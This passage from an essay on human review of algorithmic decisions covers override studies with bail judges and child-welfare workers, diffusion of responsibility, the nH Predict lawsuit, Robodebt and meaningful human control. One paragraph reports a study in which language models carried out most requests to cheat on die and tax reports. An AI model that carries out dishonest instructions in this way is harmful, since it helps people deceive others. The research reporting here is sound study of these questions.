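In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

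The other experiment tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can change its answer. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises this work by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova. In 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict how strangers had done in a maths test. The students had short profiles of the strangers and could take advice from a statistical model or from another person. The advice was almost identical, and the researchers told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

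When students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time. That share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the advice, and they were more confident in their predictions. But the adjustments made the predictions less accurate, although the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant for students who had taken the algorithm's advice.

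More worryingly, students were less likely to adjust badly wrong advice than slightly wrong advice, and when they did adjust the worst advice, they tended to change it less. This runs against one of the main arguments for human review, that a person will at least catch the absurd cases. Perhaps a short profile gave the students no reason to find any particular prediction absurd.

Letting staff adjust the software's answers could in principle reduce errors overall, even if the adjustments make those answers less accurate, because more staff would use the software. Suppose staff working alone get 30 percent of cases wrong and the software gets 10 percent wrong. If allowing adjustments raises the share of staff who use the software from 66 to 73 percent, the extra users lower the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points. The adjustments cancel this gain if they raise the error rate among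 users from 10 percent to about 12. An organisation might accept that risk if its staff would otherwise refuse to use a good system, but it has less reason to if it can require them to use it.

### Judges who override risk scores

Experiments with students and volunteers do not show how experienced officials behave when the outcome matters. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges often override algorithmic recommendations. It also describes a 2019 laboratory study in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who did not, but significantly worse predictions than the algorithm.

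*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges' legal task was to release most defendants before trial while minimising missed court appearances and new arrests. An algorithm gave each defendant scores from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

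To test whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked how many would have misbehaved if the city had instead released the 83 with the lowest scores. Fixing the release rate matters because a judge who is more lenient than the algorithm will see more misconduct even if the judge is no worse at predicting it.

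This comparison is incomplete because the judge had detained some of the 83 defendants whom the algorithm would have released, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved. However, the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

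Angelova and colleagues found that judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent of its usual level. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 percent, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random, meaning that h was no higher than f in the formula. The results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crime. The journal version, published in 2025, gives the same 90 percent figure.

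The result depends heavily on the estimate for detained defendants. Without it, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. Several ways of making the estimate gave similar answers, which is reassuring, but nobody can check it directly.

The successful judges would have been hard to identify in advance. They had about as much experience as the others, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants, so a court could not have used override rates to tell which judges were helping. The one notable difference in background was that the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

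The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. The less successful judges also put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address.

They also reacted to unrelated cases. After hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain defendants whom the algorithm rated low-risk, especially those who resembled the people typically arrested for such crimes. These judges' release rate fell by up to 12 percentage points, according to a chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the paper by the US National Bureau of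 Economic Research. The successful judges' release rate showed no such drop.

Judges also respond to how a decision might affect them personally. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can point to that advice if things go wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little.

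### Child-welfare workers and the faulty scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study real reviewers whose software gave them wrong outputs. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from the family's public records. A high enough score made investigation "mandatory", though a worker could decline with a supervisor's approval.

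The county later discovered that the system had been miscalculating some of the model's inputs, often recording a zero for families that did have a history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

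The workers often made up for scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The outcomes supported their decisions, since more than half of the underscored families they investigated received services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range. In cases where the true score should have made investigation mandatory, workers were about as likely to investigate when the screen showed a score more than 12 points too low as when it showed the correct one.

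Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 34 percent of all the cases the system labelled mandatory, and 43 percent of those it had labelled wrongly. If one label in five was wrong, for example, they overrode about 32 percent of the correct ones, so h was only about 1.4 times f. By the formula, their overrides would then make the final labels worse. But the label was never meant to be final, and a worker could have good reason to decline a case with a correctly high score, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

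In this study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have produced. The model could also be mistaken about a family, and the study can't show how often workers caught those mistakes. The county's own social workers decided whether to offer services, so that decision isn't independent evidence about the child.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call, could open county records that still contained the correct history, and had learned the job before the score existed. The screen also showed only a number, without the facts behind it, so workers who wanted to know a family's history had to look it up. The researchers think listing those facts might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

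Review that adds errors on normal days can still reduce them overall if a fault like this occurs. Suppose the insurer's software handles 1,000 claims a day and normally gets 2 percent wrong, and the clerk overrides 60 percent of wrong outputs and 2 percent of right ones. On a normal day, the clerk corrects 12 mistakes and makes about 20, a net loss of about eight. If a faulty update makes half of the outputs wrong, the clerk corrects 300 mistakes that day and makes ten, a net gain that offsets the losses from more than a month of normal days.

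A reviewer who makes decisions slightly worse on average can therefore still be worth having as a safeguard, provided they catch mistakes when the system fails badly. The Allegheny workers largely caught such mistakes when scores were low, but the doctors in the heart-sound trial did not, and the ETH students were least likely to adjust the worst advice. An insurer can't assume that its clerk will behave like the Allegheny workers unless the clerk, like them, has a separate source of information.

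A later trial of 4,681 cases in another American county measured what happened to the children. In *Better Together?* (2025, latest version February 2026), Grimon and Mills randomly chose which reports came with a similar score. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and consulted the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

Children in the group where teams had the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they didn't have to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. The improvement was greatest in complicated cases.

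Grimon and Mills's trial is strong evidence that a score can help people make decisions. It's weaker evidence that people improve on the score, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead used two statistical methods to estimate how the algorithm would have done, and by both estimates the workers with the score did better. Those estimates depend on assumptions that the randomised comparison doesn't need.

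### Why the results differ

Much of the difference depends on whether the reviewer has information the model doesn't have. The Allegheny workers had the call and the correct records, while the ETH students had little besides a short profile. A person usually weighs the same facts less consistently than a statistical model does, so there's little reason to expect a reviewer without new facts to improve the decision.

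Extra information isn't enough by itself to improve decisions. All the bail judges received a report with facts that the algorithm didn't use, including the defendant's charges, signs of mental illness and whether they were homeless. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to predict the decisions of the successful judges and of the others, using only the facts available to the original one. The successful judges did better than the predicted decisions, so the extra facts were helping them. Most judges were in the other group, and they made more mistakes with the extra facts than the algorithm predicted they would make without them.

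Reviewers might learn which facts to ignore if they got feedback, but in these settings they get little, and it is lopsided. A judge may hear that a released defendant committed a crime but can never learn that a detained one would have stayed out of trouble, so a judge who is too strict will see few signs of it. The insurer's clerk also hears from honest customers only if they complain about a refusal, and may never find out that a claim the insurer paid was fraudulent.

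Time probably matters too, but these studies don't isolate its effect. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Child-welfare workers also have only minutes for each report, yet they did much better. In the later trial, one team member looked up records while another wrote notes, so a team could do more in a few minutes than a judge reading alone. Working in teams may also have helped because members can correct one another.

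The researchers judged bail judges and child welfare workers by different standards. The bail judges had a narrow legal goal, and court records show whether releasing a defendant met it. In child welfare, the score predicts whether the county will place a child in foster care within two years, but the worker has to decide whether an investigation would help. A child may be at high risk in a family that social workers already visit every week. Another investigation would add little, so the worker is right to decline the case even though the score is correct.

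The override formula can't be applied to such a case until somebody decides what counts as a wrong output. Where the goal is vague, an organisation can describe almost any override as good judgement, but it also can't prove that its reviewers make things worse. The verdict on the bail judges is unfavourable partly because their job is easier to assess.

### What accuracy leaves out

An error rate gives every mistake equal weight, but the people affected may consider some mistakes worse than others. Suppose the software recommends 2,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and the clerk from the beginning of this section reviews them all. The clerk saves 60 honest customers from refusal but pays 95 fraudulent claims, so the number of mistakes rises by 35. The clerk has still done more good than harm if wrongly refusing an honest customer is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as paying a fraudster.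 Many people, though perhaps not the insurer's shareholders, would put that ratio much higher.

Reviewers can also shift the balance between the two kinds of mistake without being any better at telling cases apart. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a randomised trial of another bail tool, which tended to be harsher than the judge when they disagreed. A city that wanted more lenient decisions could keep the judge, but it could also change the tool's threshold, which would treat defendants more consistently.

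Who bears the mistakes also matters. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of how judges resist risk scores, describes opposite results in two states. Kentucky introduced a score hoping to release more people before trial, but judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities grew. In Virginia, following the score would have lengthened young people's sentences, and judges prevented some of this harm by overriding it.

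Accuracy and fairness sometimes conflict. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic hiring model was 91 percent accurate and the fair one 85 percent, because gender and nationality helped to predict performance in that group of applicants. A recruiter who refused to consider gender would have chosen a slightly worse performer in some pairs and earned less as a result. Each of those choices counts as a mistake under the formula, even though European law might well treat making them as part of the reviewer's job.

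## How responsibility spreads until no one holds it

Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses the claim for the damaged kitchen, and the customer asks who is responsible. The clerk says the software recommended refusal. The manager says the clerk approved it, and the company that sold the software says the insurer chose the threshold. All three replies are true, but the customer still doesn't know who is responsible.

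People often confuse three things that could have gone wrong here. The clerk may have felt less responsible because the software had already assessed the claim, and so checked less. Outsiders may be unable to tell whose action determined the outcome. Or the insurer may settle the matter by sacking the clerk, who had forty seconds and no working override. These problems can occur separately. For example, nobody may be able to trace a decision even though the clerk was conscientious, and an insurer with perfect records can still sack the wrong person.

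### Feeling less responsible in company

Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less duty to act when others share the decision. Darley and Latané (1968) tested it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* after newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping. Later research has questioned that story, but the experiment doesn't depend on it.

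Students sat in separate rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. Each heard another student start to stammer, beg for help and choke, apparently in a seizure. Every other student's voice was a recording. The researchers led participants to believe that they alone could hear the seizure, or that one or four others could hear it too. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants couldn't find out what anyone else was doing.

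| Other bystanders | Participants | Reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses a formula from the paper. If each of n bystanders helps with probability P, and they act independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. By the time the voice cut out, after about two minutes, five hesitant bystanders were about as likely to produce help as one, but they were much slower. After 45 seconds, a single bystander would have helped about half the time, and a group of five not at all.

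The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Participants who believed others were listening said this had not affected what they did. A reviewer who sincerely denies relying on colleagues could be wrong in the same way.

Groups of 13 are small, but later research confirmed the effect. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders were not strangers.

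A victim cares more about whether somebody helps than about what any one bystander does. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 public conflicts filmed by street cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of them, though on average fewer than four of the roughly 16 bystanders present did so. The study didn't test whether each person would have been more likely to help if alone.

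At the insurer, too, one person may be enough to stop a wrong refusal. The clerk in the earlier example, who judged each file without seeing the software's recommendation, caught 80 percent of wrong refusals. If two clerks can each stop a refusal, and their misses are independent, they will match that result as long as each catches about 55 percent. If each relies on the other and catches only half, together they will stop 75 percent, fewer than the one clerk caught alone.

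It is unclear whether clerks would slacken as much as the students did. The effect may be stronger among clerks because a wrong refusal involves no visible danger. But it may be weaker because colleagues know one another and can discuss a case, as OpenAI's staff did in the Tumbler Ridge case, while the students could not talk to the other listeners.

### Whether software counts as another bystander

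A clerk who sees a fraud score might think like a student who assumes that somebody else has gone for help. *Don't blame me* offers some evidence. Its 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six actions, and an AI system left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last emergency every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their responsibility for it on a seven-point scale.

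Participants who had only one option felt less responsible than everyone else. The researchers found no significant difference among those with two, four and six options, so the AI could remove four of the six choices without measurably weakening people's sense of responsibility.

That sense did not reflect how much control participants had, however. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so participants with six buttons had no more power over it than those with one. People felt responsible when they appeared to have a choice. An employer could exploit this by giving reviewers a button that changes nothing, and the paper warns that designers may be tempted to do so.

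The group with one option also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the AI always left the right action available. People therefore felt least responsible under the arrangement that worked best, at least while the AI was reliable.

Participants held the AI partly responsible for the crash, about as much as its developer. The paper's abstract reports that this did not change with the number of options, but its results include a significant difference between one option and six. Every version of the task included the AI, so the experiment can't show how responsible people would have felt without it.

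Software may also change the behaviour of the people who instruct it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked 597 people to report ten die rolls. Participants earned between one and six cents a roll, depending on the number they reported, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, and the others had a machine do it.

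About 95 percent of the people who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75 percent among those who had to tell the machine exactly what to report for each roll. It was about 50 percent when people chose example data to train the machine, and about 15 percent when they set a dial between accuracy and profit. A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same figures.

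The dial let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. A manager who tells a fraud system to minimise payouts is in a similar position. But the vagueness of the instruction may matter more than the machine, and managers could give their staff vague orders long before they had computers. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating from human helpers as from machines. In a similar game about tax, participants told machines to declare an average of 82.9 percent of their income and told human helpers to declare 85.0 percent.

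The larger difference was between the human and AI helpers. Humans carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, even though complying would have earned them more. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game. Newer models may behave differently, but an organisation that replaces a clerk with software still loses someone who might have refused.

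Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so these experiments do not establish that people felt less guilty when they delegated. The sums of money were also tiny. Participants gave orders to a machine instead of checking its work, so the results apply more to the manager who sets a target than to the clerk who reviews the claim.

### When nobody can trace the decision

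Even if everyone involved feels responsible, an outsider may not be able to tell who was. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say which of them is morally responsible for the outcome.

Thompson preferred to ask of each official whether their acts or omissions contributed to the harm, and whether they acted knowingly and freely. He rejected the usual answers, which are to hold either the person at the top or the whole organisation responsible. The first can be unfair, because a minister may have had no way of knowing what happened in a distant office. The second treats an official who objected the same way as one who falsified a file.

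This approach does not treat responsibility as a fixed amount that people divide. Suppose an engineer leaves invoices out of the software's data, a manager allows forty seconds for each claim, and a clerk approves a refusal without reading it. The insurer would have paid the customer if any one of them had acted differently, so it makes little sense to give each a third of the responsibility.

Thompson was writing about human officials. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a new problem. Manufacturers and operators traditionally bore responsibility for their machines because they could predict and control what the machines did. They can't do this when a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, so Matthias concluded that nobody could fairly take the blame. He argued that society would have to either give up such machines,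 which he considered unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap.

But the insurer can foresee harm without predicting each output. If its software gets 2 percent of 1,000 daily claims wrong, the insurer knows to expect about 20 errors a day, even if it can't say which claims they will affect. Engineers chose the training data, managers chose how much time the clerk would have, and executives chose to use the system and keep using it. They remain responsible for those choices. An outsider still has to find out who made them, which is one reason to name a responsible person beforehand.

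This objection narrows the gap to cases where everyone took reasonable care and the system still failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. Blame may be out of place in those cases, but the insurer can still owe the customer an explanation and £6,000. The objection works best for a system that does one job with a known error rate. It is weaker for a general-purpose agent whose possible failures nobody can list, although people can at least know this before they deploy it.

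### The person nearest the accident

When a decision is hard to trace, people tend to blame whoever was closest when it went wrong. Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argued, the human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", protecting the technology by taking the blame for a system over which they had limited control.

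One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close. The operators thought it was closed and cut back the cooling water. Much of the blame fell on them, although the panel had misled them.

Her account of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board, is less clear-cut. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, let the aircraft stall. They made serious mistakes with working controls, but other people had decided how the autopilot would hand over the aircraft and how much practice the pilots would get.

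A moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it. The clerk is easy to blame because their name is on the refusal and they approved it just before the harm, while the designer made a choice years earlier that slightly affected thousands of claims. Blaming the operator is sometimes fair, depending on how much control they had, but the drone experiment suggests that operators can misjudge their own control.

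### nH Predict and nursing-home stays

An American lawsuit concerns a decision that involved several parties. UnitedHealth is one of the private insurers that provide cover under Medicare Advantage, part of the US public health insurance programme that mainly serves older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth reviews nursing-home stays after patients leave hospital, using a tool called nH Predict that projects how long a patient will need to stay.

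UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of how nursing home stays are reviewed. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, works with the patient and the nursing home. The coordinator can approve a longer stay but can't refuse one. A coordinator who can't tell whether the stay meets Medicare's criteria refers the case to a medical director, a physician who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors work for naviHealth. The company says nH Predict is a tool for planning care and denies using it to decide coverage.

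In principle, this protects patients, because if a coordinator approves a stay without checking, any mistake favours the patient. But coordinators also decide which cases to send to a physician. Pressure to send more cases could shorten stays even though no coordinator ever refuses one.

STAT, a health news outlet, reported such pressure. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT cited internal documents in which managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average across many patients, staff would have more freedom in each case but would have to offset longer stays with shorter ones.

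If that report is right, everyone in the chain had a defence. The coordinators refused nobody, the physicians judged the cases they received, and the managers set a goal for the length of stays, not refusals. The company could add that a physician had made every refusal.

The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to make coverage decisions. A judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had told its members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make these decisions, so the case may depend on whether physicians made them or only confirmed nH Predict's output.

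The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, shows how hard it can be to trace such decisions. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees had been involved in decisions to end coverage for the patients the plaintiffs want to represent. The court refused to let it identify only those who had handled the named plaintiffs' cases. It ordered the company to produce documents about the tool's goals, the pay and performance reviews of coordinators and medical directors, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. It did not order UnitedHealth to produce the tool's source code, data or rules.

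The order cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, the increase doesn't show how much the software contributed.

The court left open whether UnitedHealth used the tool to make coverage decisions. According to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were still arguing in August over a late change to the company's defence. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek permission to sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than eight years after naviHealth started this work for UnitedHealth.

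### Robodebt

A royal commission, an official inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, has traced the decisions behind an Australian scheme known as Robodebt. In its July 2023 report, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the income people on benefits had declared with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. When people did not provide details such as payslips, the department often spread their annual income evenly across the year and charged them a debt on that basis.

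Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits only in the other half, when she earned nothing. She owed nothing, but Robodebt averaged her income to A$500 for every fortnight, so she appeared to have earned A$6,500 while on benefits. Simple arithmetic would have predicted this mistake, so Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines excuses no one involved in Robodebt, which was a problem of many hands.

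The commission traced the plan from one office to the next. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the law. In early 2015, the Department of Human Services told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the plan might need new legislation. But the proposal that went to the cabinet stated that no new legislation was necessary.

The commission, an inquiry that cannot convict anyone, found that Morrison had failed to ask why this had changed and had allowed the cabinet to be misled. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had known that the proposal was misleading and kept silent. Morrison rejected the findings against him, and Campbell had described the failure as an oversight.

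Once the scheme was running, catching its mistakes fell largely to the people who received the letters. Officials had previously used tax data to choose cases and then looked for evidence of what a person had earned. Now people had to find payslips, some years old, or risk a debt based on an average. In Elish's examples the operators took the blame for the system's failures, but here people outside the department had to prove they had done nothing wrong.

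Several people noticed the problem but could not stop the scheme. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior staff in 2017 that the department was charging people debts they did not owe. She clearly felt responsible but had no power to change the system. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that year that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings in a higher court and kept using averaging against other people. In 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful, and that department left it in draft.

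The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. That month, with the government's consent, the Federal Court declared that a debt based on averaging was invalid. A judge later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. Holmes's report, which came more than eight years after government lawyers first warned about averaging, included a sealed chapter that referred individuals for possible civil or criminal proceedings.

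## What personal accountability adds, and when it does harm

Catherine Holmes established who had known what about Robodebt, but years too late to prevent the harm. If an official had been required at the start to defend a single debt to someone who could question the arithmetic, the department might have noticed that a student who earned nothing while on benefits owed nothing. Supporters of personal accountability want officials to face such questions before the harm, or at least soon after it.

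A sense of responsibility doesn't guarantee such a conversation. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes responsibility from accountability. Responsibility is a duty to complete a task, which people can take on for themselves. Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify a decision, and it often comes from a law or an employer. Colleen Taylor felt responsible for the debts, but the people who could have stopped them didn't have to answer to her.

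### What a named person can do

If the insurer makes one employee answerable for refusing the kitchen claim, the customer can question that employee. She can point out that her plumber never dates his invoices and ask whether that changes the decision. A chatbot could hold the same conversation, but nobody could discipline it for a false answer.

People give false answers too, often without knowing it. Some pilots remembered cues that had never appeared, and a clerk who has to explain a refusal months later may give a reason that sounds right but wasn't the real one. The clerk's explanation is more reliable if the clerk wrote down the reasons before sending the refusal.

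A clerk who expects questions also has a reason to open page nine of the scan. But a court can make the insurer pay whether or not anyone's name is on the refusal, and the insurer sets the threshold and hires the staff. Suppose proper review would cost £2 million a year and prevent wrong refusals that now cost the insurer £600,000 in compensation and fines. An insurer that cares only about money will not pay for the review, but it would if the penalties were four times as high, even if no individual were named.

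This works if somebody detects the mistakes, but many customers give up after a refusal. A fine may also arrive after the managers who cut the review have collected their bonuses and left, leaving the shareholders to pay it. A manager who could lose the right to work in insurance can't pass that loss on to shareholders. There is therefore a case for naming individuals as well as fining the company, though it is stronger for the manager than for the clerk.

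A person can also make an exception that the rules didn't foresee. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes decision algorithms as brittle because no model can account for every condition. The customer whose pipes burst in the first week of her policy needs somebody who can see why her claim is different. But consistent rules may be fairer. Two customers with the same leak should get the same answer even if one writes better letters. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm, and racial disparities grew in Kentucky when judges ignored an algorithm's score.

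Accountability can make discretion more tolerable. When a clerk pays a claim because the customer had just moved in, and has to give that reason to an auditor, the reason becomes something close to a rule that the insurer can apply to other customers who have just moved in. If the clerk can't give a reason that would apply to anyone else, the consistent rule is probably better.

Finally, respect for people requires that whoever harms them give them an explanation. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the judge, doctor or caseworker who uses the AI. Ji argues that it also matters whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. A sympathetic clerk who can't change anything doesn't give them that power, and may even soothe them into dropping a valid complaint.

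A named clerk can also become a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they had little control over. If the insurer sacks a clerk who had forty seconds for each claim, the manager who set that limit is safer from blame, and the next clerk will make the same mistakes. Staff who fear the sack will also hide near misses from anyone who could fix the process. The best answer is to hold people accountable only for what they control, so the clerk answers for how they read the file and the manager answers for the time limit.

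### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to define more exactly when someone has enough control to answer for what a machine does. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and scholars agreed that humans should keep such control but had no detailed account of what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that being in the loop is not enough, since a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is also in the loop. It proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

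A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results, but it relied on the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An insurer's software could fail in the same way if it learned to refuse every claim from a street where a gang once staged burst pipes. It would stop the gang, as the insurer wants, but it would also refuse honest claims from a family that moved in later.

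The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. This person need not be acting at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions, but is still responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a person can be responsible for a machine's action because they chose to use the machine.

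The same person needs both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to take responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the insurer, an engineer may know the software misjudges new homeowners and assume the clerk corrects for this, while the clerk may accept blame for wrong refusals but believe the software already allows for new homeowners. Nobody then has meaningful control, even though both are acting in good faith.

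Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will allow him to do his duty, and that designers should make that check possible. A clerk could ask, before taking the job, whether anyone acts on overrides. If the insurer makes it impossible to find out, its managers bear responsibility for the wrong refusals.

This account does not require a human to approve each decision. In principle, a commander who follows a proper procedure for choosing when and where to use a weapon can control an attack that no human starts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt, however, that commanders yet understand such weapons well enough. The account therefore supports oversight by a well-informed executive more directly than approval by a clerk with a long queue of cases.

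People can also have meaningful control over software that serves bad aims, as when executives want to refuse honest claims and the software does so for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, because control makes the executives responsible for the refusals without justifying them. They leave open whose reasons a system should respond to, and how reliably, since the answers depend on how the system is used. This is a gap for anyone who wants to audit an insurer, because the insurer could choose answers that suit it.

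### When people think harder

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychological research on when expecting to answer for a decision reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, want accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and examine how people reached the decision rather than only the outcome.

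The experiment in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) helps to explain why timing and the audience's views matter. It tested a model of how people cope with accountability. In this model, if people know what the audience thinks and haven't committed themselves, they shift towards its view, which takes little effort. If they don't know, they try to anticipate objections from several sides. If they have already taken a position, they put their effort into defending it.

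Judging people only by results partly rewards luck, because a clerk can read a file carefully and still pay a skilled fraudster. Kupfer and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people performed better when they were responsible for the process of deciding, but not when responsible for the outcome. But an employer who looks only at the process may get nothing more than neat forms, like the logs that Bainbridge's operators filled in without noticing the numbers, so it makes sense to examine the outcome too.

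An ordinary complaints procedure lacks much of what makes accountability useful. A manager questions the clerk after the clerk has refused a claim, and the clerk knows the manager would like the refusal to stand. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that only specialised, carefully designed ones make people more self-critical. Accountability is more likely to help when clerks know beforehand that someone from another department may pick any file and ask how they decided it.

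### Accountability and automated aids

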